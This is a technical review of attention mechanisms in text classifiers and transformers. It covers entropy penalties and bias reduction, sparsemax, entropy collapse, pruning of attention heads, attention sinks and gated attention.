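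Training can also exaggerate the differences between words' attention weights. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) proves for another simplified setting that the largest weight approaches 1 and all others approach 0 if training continues indefinitely. In such a model, a weight of 0.99 may partly reflect how long training lasted, so it would not mean that the word was 99 times as important as the rest of the text.

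None of these proofs accounts for how an LSTM mixes information from other words into each word's hidden state. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) studies LSTM models with attention and proposes that they first learn which input and output words go together from how often they co-occur. This knowledge then guides the attention weights, which would explain why ordinary training often gives high weights to words that other measures also rank as important. The paper also argues that several heads can improve performance by making training easier, even if they don't allow the model to compute anything new. Removing a head after training would not reveal this benefit.

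## Is narrow attention a fault or an aid to interpretation?

Lin and colleagues wanted each hop to attend to a single word, but other researchers have treated narrow attention as a fault. Both sides often measure narrowness by entropy, which is low when a few positions have most of the weight. Researchers have added entropy to the training loss with opposite signs, either to narrow attention or to spread it.

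Nguyen and colleagues wanted attention maps that human readers would find convincing, so they penalised high entropy:

L = L_c + λH(α)

Here L_c is the classification loss and λ is between 0 and 1. The logarithm in H has the text length as its base, so H runs from 0 to 1. By contrast, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, rewarded high entropy in all 12 layers of a BERT classifier:

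L = L_c − 0.01 Σ_ℓ H_ℓ

The two losses also apply to different attention weights. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier has one attention distribution, which selects words for the summary. BERT's distributions determine how much each token contributes to the other tokens' next hidden states.

### Widening attention to reduce bias

Attanasio and colleagues wanted to correct hate-speech classifiers that react to the names of groups. Such a classifier can label "As a Muslim woman, I agree" as hateful because of the words "Muslim" and "woman". One cause is that researchers often collect training posts by searching for keywords. The entropy term applies to every token, so it doesn't need the list of group names that earlier remedies required.

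The entropy term widens attention during training to reduce bias. The reasoning is that a token with low attention entropy takes in little context, so the classifier overfits to the word itself. But entropy at a token such as "woman" only describes how widely its next hidden state draws on other tokens, so a low value doesn't mean that the final prediction depends on "woman". Widening attention also mixes more context into each hidden state. Tutek and Šnajder limited this mixing, by tying hidden states to their input words, to make heatmaps more informative. The entropy term could therefore reduce bias but also make the heatmap harder to read.

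To compute the entropy of token i, Attanasio and colleagues average its attention weights over the heads and apply a second softmax to the averages āᵢⱼ:

pᵢⱼ = exp(āᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(āᵢₖ)

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

H_ℓ is the average of Hᵢ over the tokens in layer ℓ. The second softmax makes even the narrowest attention look broad. In a text of 20 tokens, Hᵢ is 2.996 if the averaged weights are uniform and 2.953 if they all fall on one token. Over 12 layers, with a coefficient of 0.01, this difference changes the loss by only 0.005, which is about 5% of the classification loss when the model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9.

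Averaging over heads also allows individual heads to stay narrow. If each of BERT's 12 heads puts all its weight on a different token, Hᵢ is 2.995, almost the maximum. The term therefore rewards heads for attending to different tokens, much as an overlap penalty would, as well as for spreading their attention more widely.

Attanasio and colleagues tested the classifier on misogynous posts in English and Italian and on English tweets with various targets, known as MLMA. They measured bias on artificial sentences that insert group names into templates such as "I love all …" and "I hate all …". Half of the sentences for each name are hateful. The measures are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), where 50% is chance:

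- Subgroup AUC compares hateful and harmless sentences that contain the same name.
- The second AUC compares harmless sentences containing the name with hateful ones that don't. It is low when the name alone makes harmless sentences look hateful.
- The third AUC compares hateful sentences containing the name with harmless ones that don't. Its values were almost the same as the second measure's.

The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs. The list-based method is an earlier remedy that reduces the importance of listed group names. The last column gives F1, weighted by class size, on ordinary test posts.

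| Dataset | Classifier | Subgroup AUC | Second AUC | F1, ordinary posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | BERT | 71.0 | 66.6 | 69.6 |
| English | List-based | 78.1 | 76.6 | 57.4 |
| English | Entropy term | 80.1 | 75.2 | 70.9 |
| Italian | BERT | 47.3 | 47.5 | 81.6 |
| Italian | List-based | 45.5 | 45.9 | 80.3 |
| Italian | Entropy term | 48.6 | 48.7 | 83.3 |
| MLMA | BERT | 69.4 | 67.1 | 64.7 |
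| MLMA | List-based | 56.2 | 55.6 | 76.5 |
| MLMA | Entropy term | 74.3 | 71.3 | 83.1 |

The English results support the method best. Both AUCs rise by about nine points without loss on ordinary posts. The list-based method does slightly better on the second AUC but much worse on ordinary posts. Its subgroup AUC also fell to 68.6 when Attanasio and colleagues removed "woman" and "women" from its list. In Italian, every BERT classifier ranks the artificial sentences slightly worse than chance, so the gain there is weak evidence about bias.

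On MLMA, 88% of the test posts are hateful, so a classifier that labelled every post hateful would have a weighted F1 of about 82. The classifier trained with the entropy term scored 83.1, only about one point higher. On the artificial sentences, its weighted F1 was 40.1, compared with 50.2 for plain BERT and 33.3 for labelling every sentence hateful. Its higher AUC shows that it ranks these sentences better, but it still labels most of the harmless ones hateful.

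The training procedures differed too. The regularised classifier trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data), while plain BERT stopped early when its validation loss no longer improved. Since the entropy term changes the loss so little, a fair comparison would also train plain BERT for 20 epochs.

Attanasio and colleagues also used entropy as a diagnostic. They took a classifier fine-tuned without the entropy term, ran it on its training posts, averaged the entropy at each word, and listed the words with the lowest averages. Most were slurs and sexual insults, but the English list also included "girls", "shut", "stupid" and "trying". Many of the listed words appeared almost only in hateful posts (96% of the time for "shut"). Low entropy therefore doesn't separate slurs, which can be good evidence of hatred, from words like "girls", which usually aren't. Attanasio and colleagues recommend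 the lists only as a starting point for debugging.

The method is still available in *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for reducing bias in language models. *Mitigating Attention Localization in Small Scale* (2025) also treats concentrated attention in small versions of BERT as a fault. It spreads attention with an extra computation instead of a penalty, and reports moderate gains on most tasks in GLUE, a set of language tests that includes text classification.

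### Setting most weights to zero

Other researchers have replaced softmax so that a heatmap leaves most words blank. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced sparsemax, which returns the set of weights closest to the scores in ordinary Euclidean distance. It subtracts a threshold κ from every score and turns negative results into zero:

αₜ = max(eₜ − κ, 0)

The threshold κ is the value that makes the weights sum to 1. Suppose the five words of "the film is not dull" have scores of 0, 0.5, 0, 1 and 1.5. If only "not" and "dull" keep any weight, then κ = (1 + 1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.75. The other scores are all below 0.75, so those words get zero weight, as assumed.

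| Word | Score | Softmax | Sparsemax | Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.092 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0.5 | 0.152 | 0 | 0 |
| is | 0 | 0.092 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 1 | 0.251 | 0.25 | 0 |
| dull | 1.5 | 0.413 | 0.75 | 1 |

Sparsegen is a version of sparsemax with adjustable sparsity. Its simplest form divides the scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax, so λ = 0.5 doubles them. The heatmap then shows only "dull" and leaves out the negation.

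The zeros also affect training. With sparsemax, the effect of a word's score on the evidence in the summary is

∂(θ·s)/∂eₜ = θ·hₜ − (average evidence of the selected words)

for a selected word and 0 for any other. A word that sparsemax has excluded therefore gives training no direct reason to raise its score in that text. It can regain weight only if training on other texts changes the shared parameters, or if the scores of the selected words fall.

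Martins and Astudillo measured 82.20% accuracy on SNLI's sentence pairs with sparsemax, 82.08% with softmax and 80.99% without attention. They based their claim that the sparse selection was more interpretable on four examples. In one, sparsemax selected "rides", "on" and "camel" when the second sentence said that a boy was riding an animal.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this claim on IMDb, SST and 20 Newsgroups. They trained bidirectional LSTM classifiers and small transformers with softmax and with sparsemax, then compared the attention weights with the gradient measure of importance, separately for the input words and the hidden states. The table gives the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ).

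| Model and dataset | Words: softmax | Words: sparsemax | Hidden states: softmax | Hidden states: sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

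Sparsemax made the weights better indicators of which hidden states were important in five of the six models. In the LSTM classifiers, this partly follows from the design, because a hidden state with zero weight has no effect on the output and its gradient is also zero. The correlation between the weights and the importance of words fell in four models and rose clearly in only one, the LSTM on SST. Information passes between hidden states, so a reader can't treat a short list of important hidden states as a short list of important words.

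Meister and colleagues also varied the sparsity with sparsegen. On IMDb, the correlation with word importance fell as λ rose, and they suggested that sparsity may make attention a less faithful explanation. However, part of the fall comes from the version of Kendall's τ they used, τ-b, which corrects for ties. If no two words have exactly the same importance, the highest possible value is

√(1 − tied pairs / all pairs)

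A sparse map has many ties because all excluded words have a weight of 0. In a 179-word review, a map that correctly selects and ranks the ten most important words can't reach a correlation above 0.33. With three words, the limit is 0.18. The correlation would therefore fall as maps became sparser, even if every selection were perfect.

Meister and colleagues' other evidence that sparsity makes attention harder to interpret is also uncertain. They measured how evenly each hidden state draws on the input words and suggested that sparse attention may increase this mixing, but sparsemax slightly lowered the measure in five of the six models. They also wrote that importance spreads over more words as sparsity rises, but their printed correlations between λ and this spread are negative, which would mean the opposite. The experiments do support their more cautious conclusion that nobody should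 assume sparse attention is easier to interpret. They also mention a contrary result from 2020, in which sparse attention made explanations more useful.

A more direct test is to delete every word with zero attention weight and run the classifier again. If the remaining words explain the prediction, the prediction should stay the same. An LSTM's prediction could change because its hidden states at the remaining words may also carry information from the deleted ones.

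More recent work makes attention sparse throughout a transformer. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing language model further with a sparsity penalty while keeping its original loss unchanged. The model then uses fewer heads and connections for a given task. This could help with the mixing problem, because researchers can follow information through the layers instead of reading one final map. The paper warns against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists attention-sparse training as a way to make attention patterns interpretable, with the need for extra fine-tuning as its limitation. These results concern language models, so they don't answer Meister and colleagues' question about classifiers.

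### When narrow attention accompanies failed training

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, studied a different problem, unstable training. They tracked attention entropy during training, averaged over all positions, heads and examples. When this average dropped close to 0, which they called entropy collapse, the loss often fluctuated or grew without limit. Their experiments covered images, translation, speech and language modelling, but not text classification.

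Zhai and colleagues tested whether low attention entropy causes unstable training by multiplying an image transformer's attention scores by ten. Doing this at epoch 10 brought the entropy close to 0 and made training unstable, while after the same change at epoch 50 the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy. Larger scores also change the gradients, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. Zhai and colleagues say that a causal link remains unclear.

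They also proved how low the entropy can go. For N tokens,

H ≥ log(1 + (N − 1)β) + K√(N(N − 1)) β / (1 + (N − 1)β)

β = exp(−K√(N/(N − 1)))

K is the product of the spectral norms of two matrices, one containing the weights that compare queries with keys and the other containing the dot products between token vectors. A spectral norm measures how far a matrix can stretch a vector. The lower limit on entropy falls as K grows, so large weights make collapse possible but not inevitable. For 20 tokens, where the maximum entropy is 3.00, the lower limit is 2.95 for K = 1, 0.63 for K = 5 and 0.007 for K = 10.

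Their remedy, σReparam, controls the size of every weight matrix W:

Ŵ = γW / ‖W‖

In σReparam, ‖W‖ is the spectral norm and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The model can still learn narrow attention because γ can grow, and the method only changes how quickly the norm grows during training. For the image transformer, seven of eight training settings failed without σReparam and none failed with it. One type of translation model, with 50 layers in both its encoder and its decoder, failed in all three runs without the method and in none with it. But the 100-layer version still failed with σReparam, and another stabilising method gave better translations at 50 layers.

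Attention can have low entropy without disrupting training. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) distinguishes benign from malignant collapse. In benign collapse, each token attends almost entirely to itself, and training proceeds normally. In malignant collapse, the attention map has low rank as well as low entropy, meaning its rows are combinations of only a few patterns, and training crashes. Entropy alone can't distinguish the two because it is calculated separately for each row. If every token attends almost entirely to the same token, entropy is near 0, as it is in benign collapse.

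*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) found that a change to the attention mechanism improved transformers even though entropy stayed low in some layers. Developers can also limit attention scores directly. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of the language model Kimi K2 used clipping to keep these scores from becoming too large.

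### The same entropy on different words

The methods address different faults, and only some of the evidence comes from text classification.

| Method | Intended correction | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attanasio and colleagues' entropy term | Words that the classifier interprets without their context | Text classification |
| Nguyen and colleagues' entropy term | Maps too diffuse to convince a reader | Text classification |
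| Sparsemax | Small weights on many irrelevant words | Sentence pairs and text classification |
| σReparam | Unstable training | Images, translation, speech and language modelling |

Entropy can't show whether narrow attention is a fault, because it ignores which words get the weight. A film-review classifier could put 0.9 of its attention on "waste" or on an actor's name, and the entropy would be identical if the rest were spread in the same way. In the first case the classifier may have found good evidence, while in the second it may have learned that this actor usually appeared in badly reviewed films.

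It is more useful to measure which token receives the attention. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), small transformers learned an artificial task in which the largest value in the input offered a shortcut. In one setting, 28 of 30 single-layer models failed to generalise, and they gave that value 93% of their attention on average. The two successful models gave it 31%. In another setting, where the models didn't learn the shortcut, the 20 that failed gave the value 7% and the ten that succeeded gave it 20%. Low attention to the shortcut therefore doesn't guarantee success.

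Narrow attention can make a classifier fragile even when the tokens it focuses on are valid evidence for the class. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* tested this on artificial texts in which any single token identified the class. A single-head softmax model concentrated on a few tokens, and changing one token could easily reverse its prediction. The effect gradually disappeared with more heads and layers because different heads focused on different tokens.

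The best width also varies from text to text. The HateXplain dataset provides target attention weights based on the words annotators marked in hateful posts (*Bi-Attention HateXplain*, 2026). For normal posts the target is uniform, since no particular words make a post harmless. A penalty that always favours low or high entropy would be wrong for one of the two groups. *TQL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, instead adjusts the strength of its entropy term during training to keep entropy near a chosen value. That prevents both extremes, but a single value can't suit every text.

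Text length also complicates comparisons. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) notes that raw attention entropy depends on how much context is visible to the model. Uniform attention has an entropy of 2.94 in a 19-word sentence and 5.19 in a 179-word review, the maximum for each text. Dividing each entropy by the maximum for its text gives uniform attention a score of 1 in both, but attention split evenly between two words then scores 0.24 in the sentence and 0.13 in the review.

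Researchers have to test how the selected words affect the prediction to distinguish a focused classifier from an overfitted one. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts with a known effect. They found attention heads that focused on the names and pushed the model towards a class before it had processed the whole review. Switching off those heads reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut. Their method also traces such early decisions back to the words that caused them.

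## Do idle attention heads in transformers mean unused capacity?

A transformer classifier doesn't build one summary from one set of weights. For a 20-token sentence, the 144 heads in BERT's base version produce 144 × 20 = 2,880 attention distributions. Every token can attend to every other, including the separator token that marks the end of each text. Leaving out normalisation, the attention part of a layer adds the outputs of its heads to the vector each token already had:

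x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ oᵢₕ

Here xᵢ is the vector of token i, and oᵢₕ is the output of head h for that token. The term xᵢ is the residual connection, which carries the token's information past the heads, so the token keeps its vector if every head outputs zero. A small network then processes each token separately, with its own residual connection. IRAM had no residual connections, so a step that added nothing had to copy an earlier summary forward.

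BERT predicts the class from its classification token, so in the last layer only that token's row of each attention map, one of 20, can affect the prediction.

### Heads that attend to separators

*What Does BERT Look At?* analysed a pre-trained BERT on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, each with two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the two separator tokens, compared with about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly. Heads in early layers often favoured the classification token, and heads in late layers favoured full stops and commas.

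The paper suggests that a head attends to a separator when the head's own function doesn't apply. In one head of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs. The word with the most weight was the correct verb for 86.8% of direct objects, while tokens other than nouns mostly attended to a separator. This head is therefore specialised at some tokens and apparently idle at most others. If the separators were instead collecting information about the whole passage for other heads to use, they would have to attend broadly to the words, but they put more than 90% of their attention on themselves and each other.

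The paper also measured how strongly BERT's loss responds to small changes in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the loss responded very little to changes in the weights on separators, so slightly more or less attention to them would hardly have changed BERT's output. In this test, BERT was predicting masked words, not classifying text.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, examined versions of BERT fine-tuned on seven GLUE tasks, mostly classification. They found five patterns that recur across heads and tasks:

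- vertical stripes, where all tokens attend to the same token, usually a separator or the classification token;
- diagonals, where each token attends to its neighbour;
- a mixture of stripes and diagonals;
- blocks, where tokens attend within their own sentence of a pair;
- irregular maps that depend on the input.

To estimate how common these patterns are, Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained an image classifier on them, which reached an F1 score of 0.86. The share of maps it classified as irregular ranged from 32% on a paraphrase task (MRPC) to 61% on a task of spotting duplicate questions. Kovaleva and colleagues treated these figures as an upper limit on the proportion of heads that might capture linguistic structure beyond neighbouring words and separators.

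In the last layer, the classification token gave most weight to the separator on four of the seven tasks, including the sentiment task SST-2, and to punctuation on the other three. The model can still predict well, because earlier layers may already have brought the evidence to the classification token, and the residual connection then carries it to the output.

Similar attention patterns are weak evidence that heads do the same work, because each head has its own value matrix. Two heads that both attend to the previous token can extract different information from it. *What Does BERT Look At?* found that heads in the same layer often have similar patterns, even though training heads to differ had improved translation in earlier work. The paper suggested that attention dropout might explain the similarity. This technique sets random attention weights to zero during training, which could reward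 having several heads with the same pattern.

### Switching heads off

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads by giving every token the same attention weight. On each task, disabling some heads improved the score, by at most 0.1 points on a sentence-similarity task and 1.2 points on MRPC. Disabling all 12 heads of the first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a small dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On two larger datasets, QNLI and MultiNLI, disabling a layer lowered performance by up to 0.2 points.

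The 3.2-point gain on RTE is less impressive than it looks, because it amounts to about nine of the 277 sentence pairs in the validation set and was the best result among 12 layers tested on the same data. Disabling a randomly chosen head also helped on average on MRPC and RTE. Choosing the best result can't explain those averages, though each comes from one small validation set.

A head with equal attention weights still adds an average of all the tokens' value vectors, so setting the weights equal doesn't turn a head off, and it makes a previously idle head active. The experiment therefore tests whether a classifier needs the head's learned attention pattern, not whether it needs the head.

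Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads by replacing their outputs with zeros. In a BERT classifier fine-tuned on MultiNLI, removing a single head usually had little effect on accuracy. In the encoder of a translation model, only 8 of the 96 heads changed translation quality significantly when removed individually, and removing four of those improved it.

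Michel and colleagues then kept only the best head in one layer of BERT at a time, leaving the other layers intact. Depending on the layer, accuracy changed by between +0.10 and −0.96 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant at the 1% level. But accuracy on MultiNLI fell sharply once they had removed more than about 40% of the heads across all layers. If the single-layer changes simply added up, removing 132 of BERT's 144 heads would lower accuracy by about 3.3 points.

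Removing attention heads one at a time can miss redundancy because another head may supply the same evidence. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" when its total evidence is above 0. The residual connection contributes −1, and two heads that detect the same phrase contribute 1.5 each, for a total of 2. Removing either head leaves 0.5, so the prediction stays the same. Removing both leaves −1, which changes the prediction. Separate tests would therefore make both heads look useless even though the classifier needs one of them.

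To decide which heads to remove together, Michel and colleagues calculated an importance score:

Iₕ = average over texts of |oₕ · ∂L/∂oₕ|

The product inside the bars is a linear estimate of how much the loss L depends on the head's output oₕ. Without the absolute value, texts where the head helps could cancel texts where it does harm. Computing the score takes one forward and one backward pass per text. Ranking heads by this score for removal gave better results than ranking them by the effect of removing each one alone.

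Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned translation models in a different way. They multiplied the output of each head by a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

L = translation loss + λ Σₕ P(gₕ ≠ 0)

The gates are random during training, and P(gₕ ≠ 0) is the probability that a gate is open. Almost all gates ended up either fully open or fully closed. In the encoder experiments, Voita and colleagues kept the decoder fixed so that it couldn't compensate for the removed heads, but the remaining encoder heads could still adapt.

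| Source | Model and task | Heads removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | BERT, MultiNLI classification | About 40% | None noticeable |
| Michel and colleagues | BERT, SST-2 sentiment | Up to 60% | None noticeable |
| Michel and colleagues | BERT, MRPC and CoLA | Up to 50% | None noticeable |
| Michel and colleagues | Translation | 20% | None noticeable |
| Voita and colleagues | Translation of news, encoder only | 38 of 48 (79%) | 0.15 BLEU |
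| Voita and colleagues | Translation of subtitles, encoder only | 44 of 48 (92%) | 0.25 BLEU |

Michel and colleagues removed heads without changing anything else in the model, so their figures measure how much a trained classifier depends on its heads. Voita and colleagues instead measured how few encoder heads are enough once the remaining heads have adapted. As pruning progressed, some heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to attend to grammatically related words, and the heads with a recognisable function were removed last.

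A head with a recognisable attention pattern isn't necessarily important, though. Kovaleva and colleagues found two of BERT's 144 heads that linked words in the same semantic frame, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head didn't lower accuracy on any of their tasks.

### Why a removable head may have mattered in training

If the removable heads had never been useful, a model trained without them should perform equally well. Voita and colleagues tested this by pruning heads throughout a translation model, including its decoder, and training new models from random starting values with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned ones. The table gives BLEU scores for English-Russian news, where the full 144-head model scored 29.6.

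| Heads left | Pruned after training | Trained with few heads from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The pruned models did better at every size, by up to half a point. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important functions when there are only a few of them. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* similarly proposes that extra heads can make training easier. But the pruned models probably also had more training in total, because they started from a fully trained model and were trained further during pruning.

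Michel and colleagues removed heads from another translation model at different stages of training. After the first and second epochs, translation quality fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, which suggests that most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch, removing up to 40% of the heads left 85% to 90% of the original score. Both experiments used translation models, so their results may not hold for a pre-trained BERT that learns a classification task in a few epochs.

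Recent theory also predicts that some heads will be removable. In the simplified setting of *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, a task has F hidden features and the model has H heads. About H − F heads can be removed without much loss, leaving one per feature. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) studies how well attention can recognise relations between items. In its setting, performance depends mainly on the total size of the key vectors across all heads, so the number of heads is a poor measure of capacity. Dividing the same total key size among several heads reduces interference between relations, but heads with very small keys can't represent the relations well.

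### A weight of 0.9 that contributes almost nothing

An attention map shows only part of what a head does. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of a head as

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

The function f turns a token's vector into the head's value vector and then into the form that the layer adds to the residual connection. Token j therefore contributes its attention weight times its transformed vector. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of this product, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖.

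Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, with vectors of two entries:

| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.9 | (0.02, 0) | (0.018, 0) | 0.018 |
| "dull" | 0.1 | (−3, 4) | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |

The head's output is (−0.282, 0.4), which is nearly the contribution of "dull" alone. A heatmap would still show a dark cell at the separator and a pale one at "dull". If the weight on the separator rises to 0.999, the output shrinks to about (0.017, 0.004), so the head adds almost nothing to the residual connection.

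The vectors in BERT differ less in length than those in this example, but enough that a token with a lower attention weight can contribute more than one with a higher weight. In one head of layer 2, Kobayashi and colleagues found lengths from 0.96 to 12.66. The shortest vector would contribute 0.86 with a weight of 0.9, and the longest would contribute 1.27 with a weight of 0.1.

Throughout a pre-trained BERT, separators received large attention weights but generally contributed little. The rank correlation between a separator's weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69, compared with −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for other tokens. Separators with higher weights therefore tended to have shorter vectors, as one would expect if heads attend to separators in order to do nothing.

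This also helps to explain the small gradients in *What Does BERT Look At?*. The effect of a single weight on the loss is

∂L/∂αᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂oᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

so a short transformed vector tends to give a small gradient. The two findings support the same interpretation, but they aren't independent evidence for it.

Length is an imperfect measure too. Two long contributions can cancel each other out, and a later layer can magnify a short one. A head can also add the same long vector for every text, which carries no information about the input. Kobayashi and colleagues used Wikipedia passages and a BERT model without fine-tuning, so their measurements don't establish that heads with high separator weights are idle in a trained sentiment classifier.

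### Attention sinks: waste or a way to do nothing?

Researchers now use the term "attention sink" for a token that draws a large weight although it has little content. In language models, the sink is usually the first token, often a special marker that opens the text. Most of these models are decoders, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one available at every position.

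The softmax function helps explain why heads use sinks. Because the weights are positive and sum to 1, a head's output is always a weighted average of value vectors. This average can be close to zero only if some of the vectors are close to zero or if several cancel out. A head can easily produce a near-zero output by putting most of its weight on a sink with a short value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has unusually short value vectors. Its keys are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the token still attracts attention.

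Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes the tokens' vectors too similar to tell apart. By attending to a sink, a head mixes less. Barbero and colleagues derive a limit on how much a change in token i can affect token j after L layers:

‖∂vⱼ/∂vᵢ‖ ≤ C^L Σ (product of the weights along a path from i to j)

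The sum covers all paths through the layers, and C limits how much any one layer can enlarge a difference. Suppose each layer has one head, which puts 0.8 of its attention weight on the sink. If we ignore the residual connections, the attention weights along a path through ordinary tokens in three layers multiply to at most 0.2³ = 0.008. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token can also change them.

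To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the language model Gemma 7B. The effect spread much further when they left out the start marker. The comparison is imperfect, because a model can come to depend on its marker. In small models they trained with the marker always first, leaving it out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

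One head in Gemma's first layer supports the idea more directly. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and hardly any elsewhere, much like the head for direct objects in BERT.

Barbero and colleagues also expected stronger sinks in larger models. They used a measure called the sink rate, the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, they obtained these values for Meta's Llama 3.1 models:

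| Model | Heads | Sink rate | Heads below the threshold (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1,024 | 46.0% | 553 |
| 70B | 5,120 | 73.5% | 1,357 |
| 405B | 16,128 | 78.3% | 3,501 |

The share of heads below the threshold falls with model size, but their number grows more than sixfold. So a high sink rate in a large model doesn't mean few heads are active.

Context length also affected how many sinks formed. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. Yet BERT had strong attention to separators in passages of at most 128 tokens. Although BERT differs from these models in several ways, including attention in both directions, long contexts alone are unlikely to explain its idle heads.

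The opposing view treats sinks as a side effect of softmax. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* notes that heads that don't focus on the relevant token have to attend to irrelevant ones. The paper compares softmax with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the total:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(eⱼ))

With softmax-1, the attention weights can sum to less than 1. If all 20 tokens of a sentence have a score of −5, ordinary softmax still gives them a total weight of 1, while softmax-1 gives them only 0.12. In the paper's theoretical model, softmax-1 reduced the attention scores of irrelevant heads and led to more specialised heads.

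### Giving heads an off switch

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept softmax and added a gate after it. The gate computes a number between 0 and 1 from the current token's vector x and multiplies the head's output by it:

o′ = σ(xW_g) · o

Here σ is the sigmoid function and W_g is a learned matrix. This gate can silence a head at one token and leave it active at the next, whereas Voita and colleagues' gates remove a head for every input.

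The average share of attention on the first token was 46.7% without the gate and 4.8% with it. In one layer, the shares were 83% and 4%. The table compares versions of a language model with 15 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. MMLU tests general knowledge and is scored in percent.

| Version | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU |
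|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 32 query heads per layer | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| 48 query heads per layer | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| Gate with one number per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate with one number per output entry | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.82 |

In this model, the simple gate controlling when heads act lowered perplexity about three times as much as 16 extra heads per layer did, while adding less than 1% as many parameters. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain partly to sparse gating, where many gate values are close to 0, and partly to the nonlinearity that the gate introduces. The improvement therefore doesn't measure only how much attention sinks hurt performance.

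These results are evidence against Barbero and colleagues' stronger claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. Qiu and colleagues' gated models had no sinks, and they gained more than 10 points on RULER, a test with long inputs. The results fit the weaker claim that heads need a way to do nothing, because a gate provides one without a sink. A gate could also limit mixing, since closing it stops a head from passing information between tokens.

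A sink can therefore be useful in a standard transformer but still inefficient. Barbero and colleagues note that other researchers have linked sinks to difficulties with quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Work on reducing sinks has continued, for instance in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026). The arguments for sinks and for gates are both based on language models. Neither Barbero and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues tested whether removing sinks makes a text classifier more accurate.

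### How to find inactive heads

Gates make heatmaps even less suitable for finding idle heads. In a gated model, a token's contribution is the gate times the weight times the transformed vector. A head can have clear, varied attention to meaningful words while its gate is almost closed. Several measures can replace or supplement visual inspection, but each has a blind spot:

| Measure | Sign of inactivity | What it can miss |
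|---|---|---|
| Sink rate | High average weight on the sink | Heads that act on only a few tokens |
| Length of the head's output | Short vectors | Small changes that later layers magnify |
| Importance score | Little estimated effect on the loss | Large effects that a linear estimate doesn't capture |
| Removing one head | Little change in predictions | Heads that cover for one another |
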